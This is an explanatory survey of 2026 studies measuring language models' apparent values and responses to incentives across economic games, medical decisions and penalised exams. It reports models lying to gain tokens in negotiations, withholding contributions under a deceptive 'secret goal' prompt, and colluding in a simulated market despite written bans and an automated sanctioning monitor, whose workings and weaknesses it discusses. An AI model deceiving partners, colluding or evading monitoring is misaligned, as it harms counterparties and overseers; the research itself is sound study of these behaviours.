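Utility rises with x only if 1 − 2a is positive, so the agent keeps more than half only if a is below 0.5. With a = 0.3, keeping everything gives 10 − 3 = 7, which beats the 5 from an equal split. With a = 0.6, keeping everything gives only 10 − 6 = 4, so the agent splits equally. Keeping less than 5 is never best, because it costs money and puts the agent behind. Unless a is exactly 0.5, then, an agent that made no errors would give away either nothing or half, and under this function a gift of one third can only be noise.

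### Even splits and their explanations

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had ten open models play a version of the dictator game. One player proposes how to split a pot of money. If the other player accepts, they split it that way; if not, the proposer keeps it all. A proposer who cares only about money should offer nothing. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick usually offered close to nothing, but most models offered about half, whatever the size of the pot.

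Cook and colleagues estimated the weight on being ahead for nine models. It was 0.17 for Maverick and ranged from 1.48 (Microsoft's Phi 4) to 3.68 (the research model OLMo 2) for the other eight. They could not fit a tenth model, Gemma 3, because its offers never varied. A 2022 meta-analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi put the human averages at about 0.42 for being ahead and 0.49 for being behind. From this comparison, Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do.

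Taken literally, a weight above 1 means that the agent would destroy its own money to shrink its lead, since losing one unit costs it 1 and saves it a. Nobody offered the models that choice, and the offers they made cannot establish weights of this size. The offers show only how quickly the probability of an offer falls on either side of an even split. The researchers therefore had two slopes from which to estimate three unknowns (a, b and the amount of noise). For Phi 4, a = 0.99 and b = 0.66 with half as much noise predict exactly the same offers as the published a = 1.48 and b = 1.82. The comparison with people still holds, because a must be at least about 0.7 for each of the eight models as long as b is not negative.

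Some of the generosity looks like a misreading of the rules. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that such offers are "commonly accepted". Acceptance matters to the proposer in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here a refusal gives the proposer everything. Another prompt asked the models to advise a proposer who wanted as many points as possible. Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout then recommended offering about 1%, although they offered about 44% when they were the proposer. They could work out the selfish offer but didn't make it themselves, which fits a preference for fairness. Phi 4 and OLMo 2 still recommended offering slightly more than half, which doesn't maximize the proposer's points, so the dislike of being ahead estimated from their choices probably partly reflects a mistake.

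Cook and colleagues then disguised the game. In one version, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount on a position that the trader could otherwise sell at full price. The payoffs work as in the dictator game, but offers generally moved towards zero, and OLMo 2's fell from about half to less than a tenth. The models' written reasoning suggests that the disguise works partly by leading them away from the academic literature on such games. The change need not be irrational, since a person who shares a windfall with a stranger might refuse to give a bank a discount. But it means that a single estimate of a model's dislike of inequality applies only to the setting in which it was measured.

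The researchers could also shift the offers without changing the prompt. They ran the models on pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in the models' internal activations, the numbers passed between a network's layers. Adding a multiple of this difference while a model answered moved its offers towards nothing, and subtracting it moved them towards half. The difference computed from the currency version also worked on the plain dictator game, so the two versions must use some of the same internal computations. At extreme strengths, this method even made Gemma 3 offer equal splits. Asking the models to answer as one of 60 fictional people had much less effect, except on Gemma 3.

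### Patience in a job search

In the job-search task, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and a wage offer each day, and can take the job permanently or wait for a better one. The choice depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar received tomorrow. Accepting a wage w is worth w + δw + δ²w + … = w/(1 − δ). A more patient worker waits for a higher wage, so the lowest wage a model accepts reveals its δ.

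The larger models usually had a clear cut-off, while the smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every offer. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a permanent wage below the benefit, which no level of patience can justify. Gemma 3 had a clear cut-off in 1,080 experiments, but only 874 of these cut-offs matched any discount factor.

The average daily discount factor, δ, ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 across models and prompts. Even at 0.8 a day, a dollar due in a week is worth only 21 cents now. Estimates for the same model and prompt varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 in nearly every case. When Cook and colleagues presented the task as the sale of a financial asset instead of a job search, the implied δ fell by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and rose by 0.38 for Phi 4.

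These numbers probably reflect errors more than preferences. The job-search prompt told the models to maximise their lifetime income, so they had no reason to discount future income beyond the stated risk of dying. A higher risk should make a worker more willing to accept a job today, but it had no clear effect on the cut-offs of seven of the eight models, and it made the eighth, OLMo 2, less willing.

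### A model of values and mistakes

Abels and colleagues try to keep mistakes out of the estimated values with what they call the Preference-Behavior Model, which estimates both together. It begins with a utility function for games in which the agent earns X tokens, its partner earns Y and the environment gains or loses E:

U = w₁[(1 − s)X + sY] − w₂|X − Y| + w₃E

Here w₁ is the weight on money, and s is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's earnings. The weight w₂ measures dislike of a gap in either direction, and a negative value means the agent likes gaps. The weight w₃ is on the environment. The absolute values of the three weights add up to 1, which fixes their scale.

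The next part describes planning. For every action, the researchers calculate a far-sighted value and a short-sighted one. The far-sighted value adds up the changes in utility over all the remaining rounds, with each later round discounted by δ, and assumes that the agent will choose well in future. The short-sighted value counts only the current round. Each set of values then goes into the logit rule with precision β, along with a bonus h for repeating the previous action:

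P(action) ∝ exp(β × value + h if the action repeats the last one)

This gives two sets of probabilities, P_far and P_near, which combine as follows:

P(action) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_far + ωP_near] + ε/11

The agent looks only one round ahead with probability ω. With probability ε it lapses, picking at random among the eleven available actions. The method estimates four quantities that describe values and five that describe behaviour. It initially assumes that good planning is likely and lapses are rare, then updates these assumptions using the observed choices. It produces a range of plausible combinations of these quantities, because the same choices can often have more than one explanation.

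Assuming perfect play instead can lead an analyst to badly misjudge an agent's values. Suppose a game has two rounds, and every token a player puts into a shared fund returns 0.7 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner. The partner contributes a fixed amount in the first round, then copies the agent's first-round contribution in the second. Giving one token in the first round costs the agent 0.3, but the partner then gives one more token in the second, which returns 0.8 to the agent. Both players end up 0.5 better off, so a far-sighted agent who cares about either player's money will give. An agent who gives nothing may be short-sighted, but an analyst who rules out bad planning has to explain the choice by the agent's values. If contributions also harm the environment, as in some of the scenarios Abels and colleagues used, the analyst may conclude that the agent wants to protect the environment.

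### Three games and fifteen instruments

Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games with a scripted partner. The prompt included the partner's rule. One game was a public goods game like the example above. In the collective-risk dilemma, players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall short of a target. In the common-pool resource dilemma, players draw on a shared stock that regrows but collapses if they take too much. Each game had 500 scenarios of one to five rounds, with varying payoffs, partners and environmental stakes.

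The models played both without any instructions about values and under 24 persona profiles. Some profiles gave the model a single concern, such as its own earnings or the environment, and others gave it two or three equal concerns. The models also made 220 choices across 15 tests of their values. Ten were established tests of people's values, such as dividing money with a passive recipient, and the researchers designed the other five.

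Without a persona, all three models looked public-spirited in the battery. They weighted the recipient's payoff about as heavily as their own and put a high weight on the environment. In the games, the weight on the partner's payoff fell almost to zero, and the weight on the environment was also much lower. Aversion to inequality was close to zero in both settings, whereas Cook and colleagues estimated a strong aversion for a different set of models.

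To see whether these differences mattered for behaviour, the researchers used the battery's weights to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In all three games, every model earned more for itself than predicted, so poor planning across rounds cannot explain the whole mismatch.

The models might still have had consistent reasons for treating the battery and the games differently. The battery's recipient can only accept what the model gives, whereas the partner in the games is another player who follows a fixed rule. In the battery, money goes to an environmental organisation or is used to retire emission permits, while the games use abstract environmental units. Abels and colleagues also used only one description of each game. The mismatch is strong evidence against using the battery to predict play, but weaker evidence against the models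 having stable values.

The persona profiles provide a check on the method, because the researchers knew what each model was supposed to value:

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of intended with estimated weights | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Environmental weight of the profile that cares only about the environment (intended: 1) | 0.879 | 0.985 | 0.423 | 0.945 |

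Choices in the games reflected the profiles' broad priorities well, but not finer differences. For example, profiles with intended weights on money of one third and one half had almost the same average weights in the games, 0.471 and 0.484.

Abels and colleagues then predicted choices in scenarios they had left out of the fit. In every game and on all six measures, the full method predicted choices better than a version that took the values from the persona prompt and estimated only the errors. Estimating values by assuming near-perfect play also gave worse predictions.

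For the harder test, they fitted the method to one game and used it to predict another without adjustment. They compared its predictions with those of a perfect planner that had the values specified in the persona prompt. The transferred fit predicted the chosen action more accurately than the planner in most comparisons, including every prediction of the collective-risk dilemma. It did slightly worse than the planner when predicting Qwen's choices in the common-pool game, and when predicting Muse's public goods choices from its common-pool play. Fits from the collective-risk dilemma predicted the other two games best.

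The transferred fit also had a lower, and therefore better, negative log-likelihood in every comparison. This score is minus the logarithm of the probability that a method gave to the action actually chosen, so a probability of 0.3 scores 1.2 and a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9. This result is weaker evidence than the gains in accuracy, because the perfect planner puts nearly all its probability on one action and scores very badly whenever a different action is chosen.

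Part of the success comes from the personas. Every game used the same persona prompt, so agreement between games shows that a model follows one instruction in similar ways under different rules. It is weaker evidence that a model without instructions has lasting values. The researchers also transferred the error estimates along with the weights, so some of the predictive power may come from a model's planning habits. But the battery used the same persona prompts too, and its estimates of the weights on money and the environment generally matched a game's estimates less closely than another game's estimates did.

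### Stated and revealed costs in medical decisions

If questionnaires predict play poorly, one could ask a model directly how it weighs the consequences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared such answers with the values implied by decisions under uncertainty. They described patients to GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The cases came from four diagnostic problems: heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. In separate prompts, they asked for the probability p of the condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The expected costs of these decisions are

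- diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- rule out: p × cost of a missed illness
- defer: cost of deferring

Yamin and colleagues fitted the relative costs with the logit rule, then asked the models what costs they would use. The table gives the percentage of decisions that each set of costs explains, meaning that the model chose the option with the lowest expected cost:

| Source of the costs | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
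|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's statement, in general | 24.2 | 58.0 | 41.2 | 54.8 |
| Model's statement, for the case | 28.0 | 57.9 | 32.4 | 60.4 |
| Fitted to its decisions | 82.2 | 74.6 | 73.1 | 61.3 |
| Fitted, with the true probability in the prompt | 89.8 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 90.6 |

The fitted costs had an advantage because they were estimated from the same decisions they were then used to explain. Some models also deferred almost every time on some problems, which a very low cost of deferring easily explains. For Llama 4 Scout, the fitted costs did hardly better than its own statement about the case. But the gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is too large to dismiss. In the diabetes cases, the fitted costs explained 98.6% of its decisions, while its stated costs explained none.

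In a more demanding test, Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use and predicted how much the models' losses would fall if they adopted these costs but kept their old beliefs. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. The models often adopted the costs only partly. Some fitted ratios even moved in the wrong direction, 12.5% of them for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Refitting the costs to the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.91, but this was no longer a prediction because it used the decisions themselves.

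The researchers also gave the models the true probability of illness. If a model maximises expected utility, better information should change its beliefs but not the costs it assigns to errors. Predictions based on this assumption had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers also refitted the costs, because the models now deferred less, as if they assigned a higher cost to deferring. The last row of the table shows that GPT-5 with high reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 acted almost perfectly consistently once they saw a probability. However, the costs implied by these decisions differed from the ones implied by their unaided decisions.

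### What stable values would require

These models may still have stable values that depend on context, as human values do. A model might favour fairness between two people, profit in a currency trade and caution when nobody has stated a probability. But this explanation is testable only if someone can say in advance which changes of context will matter. If the weight given to each value can change with every prompt, the explanation fits any behaviour.

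The transfer between games partly meets that standard, because a single set of weights and error rates predicted choices under new payoff rules. The move from the battery to the games does not, and neither does the change in implied costs when a prompt includes a probability. So it is reasonable to speak of a model's values in a narrow sense, as weights that predict its behaviour in closely similar tasks. Anyone putting a model in charge of a budget or shared resource would do better to estimate those weights from trial runs of the job than from a questionnaire or the model's own account.

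## How choices change when payoffs and penalties change

Weights estimated from past choices help predict a model's behavior only if the model also responds when an action's payoff changes. For example, a rational agent should stop taking an action once the fine for it exceeds any possible gain. Researchers have tested models in three settings where the best response is fairly easy to calculate: a negotiation with a penalty for lying, a market with fines for collusion, and an exam that deducts points for wrong answers.

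### A penalty for lying

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had two copies of the same model divide 100 tokens. Each copy was privately told how much a token was worth to it. After three rounds of discussion, each declared a value, and the tokens were split in proportion to the declarations, so a copy could get more tokens by overstating its value. The prompt gave the expected penalty for a misstatement, which was 0, 80 or 250.

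Suppose that a token is worth 2 to both copies, which is one of the 15 pairs of values in the experiment. If both are honest, each gets 50 tokens, worth 100 to it. A copy that declares 18 against an honest 2 gets 18/20 of the tokens, or 90, worth 180. The lie gains 80, so a penalty of 80 exactly cancels it. (This takes a copy's payoff to be its tokens multiplied by its true value, which fits one copy's remark about its "per-token valuation".)

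On the same reading, lying to an honest opponent gains at most about 231 for any pair of values, so a penalty of 250 makes every such lie a net loss. With a penalty of 80, a large enough lie to an honest opponent would still gain more than the penalty in 13 of the 15 pairs.

Zaman and colleagues ran 5,400 of these negotiations with six models. They counted a declaration as a lie if it exceeded the true value by more than 10%, and summarised each model's response to the penalty as a standardised slope, which is negative if the model lies less as the penalty rises.

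| Model | Slope of lying against penalty | Lies that overstate the value by more than 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.40 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.346 | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.341 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | about −0.23 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.159 | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.022 | 1% |

The slope for Grok 4 is implied by the average for all six models. Two model names are uncertain because the researchers' list of model identifiers gives GPT-5 for the model labeled GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 for the one labeled DeepSeek V4 Pro.

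The first five are reasoning models, and their lying fell to nearly zero at a penalty of 250. Llama, the only non-reasoning model, barely changed. Claude's overall lying rate was also low, at 11.9% compared with Llama's 9.5%, but its slope was about seven times as steep, so Llama's low rate doesn't seem to explain its weak response.

The penalty is the same however large the lie is, so an agent that decides to lie should tell a very large one. Four of the models usually did, and some of their declarations reached the experiment's limit of a trillion. Llama and Claude mostly told small lies, which make little sense when there is a penalty. An agent with a true value of 10 that declares 12, when the other agent honestly declares 2, gains tokens worth about 24 but incurs a penalty of 80 or 250. Zaman and colleagues think that Llama was not weighing the penalty against the gain, which fits its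 slope and its small lies. The experiment included only one model that lacked reasoning, so we can't tell whether that was the cause.

Payoffs did not fully determine the choices of even the models that responded to them. In one negotiation with no penalty, two copies of Claude played each other. The first valued a token at 80 and the second valued it at 1. Honest declarations would have given the first copy almost 99 tokens. It refused to understate its own value, calling this dishonest, but then urged the second copy to declare 80 too. The second copy agreed, and each got 50 tokens. The scoring counts this as a lie by the second copy, although the first copy, the supposed victim, had proposed it.

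### A sentence about performance

The same study's public goods game has six players and lasts eight rounds. The players get 20 tokens each at the start of a round, and each chooses in secret how much of that to pay into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8, and the agents share it equally. The tested model plays with the same five agents throughout the experiment.

Here the incentive was only a sentence in the prompt, ranging from "Your performance is not tracked" to a statement that the agent's final token balance was its "only performance metric". Changing this sentence had little effect on the share of tokens that the models withheld, with an average slope of 0.054. Changing the instructions from a ban on manipulation to permission for it had a larger effect, with an average slope of 0.168. Grok 4 withheld nothing under the ban and 96% of its tokens under the permissive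 instructions. In the bargaining game, the penalty had a larger effect than the framing of the instructions, with average slopes of 0.250 and 0.112.

Zaman and colleagues conclude that verbal incentives have no effect unless the structure of the rewards changes too. But the "permissive" instructions in the public goods game did more than give permission. They included a "secret goal" of maximising the model's own tokens through deception, and a direction to "promise high contributions but give less". A model that simply follows these instructions will withhold tokens, regardless of how it weighs the payoffs.

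The incentive sentence changed no payoff, so an agent that already wanted tokens had just as much reason to withhold them without it. The growth of the pool does change the payoffs, but it should not matter much to a selfish agent, because with six players each contributed token returns only 0.2 to 0.3 tokens to the giver. The other players can vote to penalise a free-rider, which complicates this slightly. The small slopes in this game are therefore close to what one would expect of a rational but selfish agent, and they provide little evidence about whether models respond to incentives.

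The bargaining penalty and the sentence about performance are both just text, but only the penalty changes which declaration earns the most. So the difference is not simply one between real and verbal rewards.

Some verbal incentives did have an effect. In another of the study's tasks, a committee member with a secret tie to one candidate became more biased when promised points in the prompt for that candidate's success (slope 0.181). In an email-sorting task, a sentence about performance had an effect on Gemini (slope 0.203) and Grok (0.187) but little on Claude and GPT-5.5. The tasks use different measures, so their slopes are not strictly comparable.

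### Two firms and two products

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of two firms that can both make the same two products, following a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues. The numbers in that earlier experiment show why such firms might collude.

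In that experiment, the price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity of it. Suppose one firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. If each firm chooses the quantities that maximize its profit given the other's output, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. This is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its output alone.

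The firms can do better by dividing the market. If each makes 60 units of the product it makes more cheaply and none of the other, prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. A firm could then earn an extra $200 in a single round by also making 20 units of its rival's product, but the rival would have reason to retaliate. Since the game repeats, the division can last without the firms communicating.

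Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, the models received only the market data and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. In the second, the prompt also prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored. In the third, a program monitored the market for signs of collusion and imposed sanctions. It began with warnings, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and could finally suspend the firm. Every round, each model received a notice of both firms' status.

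To measure collusion, the researchers compared each product's market concentration and each firm's degree of specialisation with the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. They combined the results into a tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). They did 90 runs under each regime, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible pairings.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
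|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The sanctions lowered the average tier in all six pairings. When both firms used the same model, the prohibition lowered the average tier from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

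### Fines or instructions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues draw a general lesson for designers, who should not count on models to follow norms but "can rely on response to payoff gradients", along with limits on what agents can do. They give a condition for deterrence:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, p is the probability that collusion triggers a sanction, and S is the expected loss if it does. In the example above, dividing the market gains each firm $356 a round. A fine of 35% of a colluding firm's $1,800 profit costs it $630, which is enough to make collusion unprofitable if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. If the fine is 100% of that profit, a 20% chance is enough.

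The program imposed 427 fines in 90 runs, nearly five per run, and a quarter of the runs still ended in the strong or severe tiers. If the models were responding to these payoffs alone, a few fines would probably have deterred them. In one run, a firm controlled by GPT-5 Mini had lost $3,028 in total, including one fine of $1,442, and faced a penalty rate of 100%. At round 25, it still had not completed any rounds that counted towards its rehabilitation.

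Besides announcing fines, the notices included advice to "diversify across commodities" and a count of each firm's progress towards compliance, so a model could have reduced its specialisation because of the advice rather than the fines. The written prohibition on specialisation had little success, which suggests that a general ban is not enough. But under that prohibition, individual firms were not told round after round that they were under review and what to do next. An experiment with the same notices and no fines, or with fines and no advice, would separate the two explanations.

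The measure of collusion can also make models look collusive when they have not found a profitable scheme. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that the models in the 2024 experiment often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. At the prices and costs above, this earns each firm about $1,438 a round, slightly less than in the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, and buyers pay $57.50 instead of about $63. The specialisation alone would still put these firms in the severe tier, so a move to a lower tier need not mean lower prices. Total profit did fall under the sanctions, but the researchers attribute this partly to the fines themselves.

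Experiments with simpler programs give cleaner evidence about payoffs. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues of pricing agents that used Q-learning, a method that updates an estimate of each action's value after every payoff. The agents learned to collude, but collusion fell almost to zero as the researchers raised a penalty for above-average prices. However, that penalty was part of the agents' learning rule, whereas a language model receives information about fines only as text.

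Idowu and colleagues also point out several obstacles that don't arise in a laboratory market. It may be impossible to tell which of several agents caused a collusive outcome. A developer can change a sanctioned model slightly and release it again with a clean record. Heavy sanctions might also discourage useful cooperation, which can look much like collusion. The first two obstacles lower p or S in the deterrence condition, and a designer could not fix them by making the model more sensitive to payoffs.

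### When to answer a question

Exams with penalties for wrong answers provide a more exact test, because the best policy depends on a single number. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. If an agent's answer is correct with probability c, its expected score from answering is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)c − λ

The expected score from answering is positive only if c > λ/(1 + λ), so the agent should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. With λ = 4, the threshold is 80%. An agent that is 90% confident expects 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points from answering. At 70% confidence, it expects 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 points and should abstain. The threshold rises to about 91% at λ = 10 and 99% at λ = 100.

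Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on this rule with penalties of up to 100. (They are a different team from the Wang group that ran the budget tests.) They told the models the scoring but not the threshold, and asked for a confidence level with each answer. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields).

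They measured regret, the expected score that a model gives up by departing from the rule, taking its stated confidence at face value. A model that answers at 70% confidence when λ = 4 has a regret of 0.5, because its expected score is −0.5 and it would have scored 0 by not answering. Dividing by 1 + λ gives a normalised regret of 0.1, which is the distance between the model's confidence and the threshold. The table gives averages on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, with scores also divided by 1 + λ.

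| Model | Stated confidence | Decisions that fit the rule | Normalised regret | Actual score | Score if it followed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | 40.3% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | 61.9% | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | 25.6% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50.6% | 19.2% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | 14.8% | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
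| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.2% | 27.4% | 0.135 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.7% | 18.1% | 0.097 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76.1% | 11.9% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemma 3n | 87.5% | 37.3% | 0.069 | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 93.5% | 49.2% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The ten models answered almost every question, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. GPT-5-nano answered most questions even in a range of penalties where it needed at least 91% confidence to justify answering, though its confidence averaged only about 50%. All ten models would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

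A model can have low regret and still judge its own accuracy poorly. Qwen3-Next Thinking has the lowest regret in the table because it nearly always reported high confidence, but its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 82 percentage points on average. Applying the rule to its answers improves its score, which is still one of the worst. GPT-5-nano has the highest regret and the most to gain from the rule because it expressed doubt more often.

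On the easier questions in GSM8K, following the rule changed most models' scores only slightly. It made GPT-5-nano's score a little worse because that model was less confident than its accuracy warranted.

Wang and colleagues also told the models to abstain if they were not confident enough to answer. This changed very little, and the researchers conclude that the models have a deep tendency to answer. The wording of the prompts may have contributed to this result. Both versions included the instruction "Provide your best answer in your own words", and the first mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rules. A model trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat this as a request to answer.

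### Naming the option to abstain

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested how much such wording matters. Moon used a scoring rule proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues, which gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from scale, this is the same game with λ = t/(1 − t), and the threshold is t. The prompt states the threshold, so the model doesn't need to derive it.

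Moon gave 500 factual questions to 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Changing the threshold had little effect. When it rose from 50% to 90%, abstention fell slightly despite the stricter rule, by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and 5.5 points without it.

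A model that already abstains on over 90% of questions has little room to abstain more. But Moon also tested eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and some that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions showed the same lack of response. Raising the threshold increased their abstention rate by at most 3.4 points. Answers to individual questions can also be inconsistent. A model with fixed beliefs should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one, but one version did something like this on 40% of the questions.

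The models might simply not know how likely they are to be right, so Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means switching exactly at the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt left out the question and the answer and posed only the decision. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 even when shown its own answer, but a higher threshold hardly affected its decisions on ordinary questions. So a model may be able to compare a probability with a threshold but not do so when it answers questions.

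Larger models do respond to some extent. Moon reports that the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Moon also describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew. Those models made better choices when the researchers posed the decision on its own or divided the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

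The reward for abstaining may affect models' choices more than the penalty for errors. Moon cites this result from *I-CALM* (2026), which tests prompts that encourage abstention without changing the model. However, the size of that reward barely affected the models Moon tested. The two findings are consistent if models respond to whether abstaining earns anything but not to how much it earns.

Researchers can also decide for the model whether it answers or abstains, by applying the threshold to its confidence afterwards. This raised scores for all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam. In Moon's experiment, it worked well at a 50% threshold after a correction for overconfidence, but the correction did not always carry over to new questions. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with many obscure subjects, the method did worse at a 75% threshold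 than always abstaining.

### Training with a penalty

Penalties can also be applied during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this on GSM8K problems and found that how often the model abstained depended heavily on the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so answering every problem would score higher than abstaining on every problem only if the penalty was less than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the reward for a right answer. After training with a penalty a quarter of that threshold, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. With a penalty four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

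Training moved behaviour in the right direction, but the model learned a single policy for all problems. Under the large penalty, a rational agent would answer only if its chance of being right was at least about 90%, so it would have kept answering the problems it always got right. At a penalty 1.25 times the break-even level, the model still answered 94% of problems. Answering that many was reasonable, because its accuracy improved during training and soon passed the required 75%.

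A user might want one model that can follow different thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why earlier attempts to train one failed. A common training method has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. If half the answers are right, half are wrong and λ = 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, which the adjustment leaves unchanged. If λ = 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so they also become 1 and −1. The larger penalty affects training only when the attempts at a question include right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which He and colleagues found was rare.

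Removing the division and scaling down the very large penalties as training went on produced a model, based on Qwen3-4B, that responded to the accuracy target in its prompt. It abstained on about 19% of questions when the target was 10% and 49% when it was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still 9 points short of the 90% target. Models trained by the older methods hardly responded to the target.

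### Where penalties change behaviour

A model can compare the bargaining penalty directly with a gain it works out from the rules, but to weigh an exam penalty it must also factor in its own chance of being wrong. This probably explains part of the difference in how models respond to the two penalties, but not all of it, because most of Moon's models ignored the threshold even when the prompt supplied the probability.

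Reasoning ability does not seem to be enough either. All five reasoning models in the bargaining game responded to the penalty, but DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next Thinking kept answering on Humanity's Last Exam. These two models may have reasoned about the question but not about whether to answer it. That would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that models improved when asked about the decision separately.

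Another possibility is that penalties work when they push a model towards something it already tends to do. Developers train models to be honest, so a fine for lying encourages an existing habit. They also train models to be helpful, but an exam penalty gives them a reason to withhold an answer. Reversing the bargaining game to fine honest declarations would help test this. A model that follows payoffs should then lie, while one that had only taken the penalty as a reminder to be honest would pay the fine.

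Even the successful cases mostly show that models notice a penalty, not that they weigh its size. A fine of 250 makes lying to an honest opponent unprofitable for every pair of values, so a model could avoid lying by treating any large fine as a prohibition. The fine of 80 is a better test because a payoff-maximising agent that expects its opponent to be honest would still lie when the values are 3 and 10, but not when they are 1 and 2. For an exam, a user who knows the penalty for an error can avoid relying on the model to weigh it by asking for the model's confidence, checking that confidence against past results on similar questions, and applying the threshold λ/(1 + λ) outside the model.

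## What happens when the stakes are raised

Unlike a fine, multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number (the payoff scale k) doesn't change which action gives the highest payoff. Under one assumption, a rational agent should therefore play exactly as before. This is an unusually clean test, because researchers can just check whether a model's play changes, without having to know how it ought to play.

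### The prisoner's dilemma at two scales

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects under interrogation each choose whether to stand by the other (cooperate) or betray him (defect). The table shows the penalties in the version that Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (accepted by *Interface Focus*). The first number in each cell is the penalty for the player who chooses the row.

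| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1, cooperate | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| k = 1, defect | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |
| k = 10, cooperate | 20, 20 | 100, 0 |
| k = 10, defect | 0, 100 | 60, 60 |

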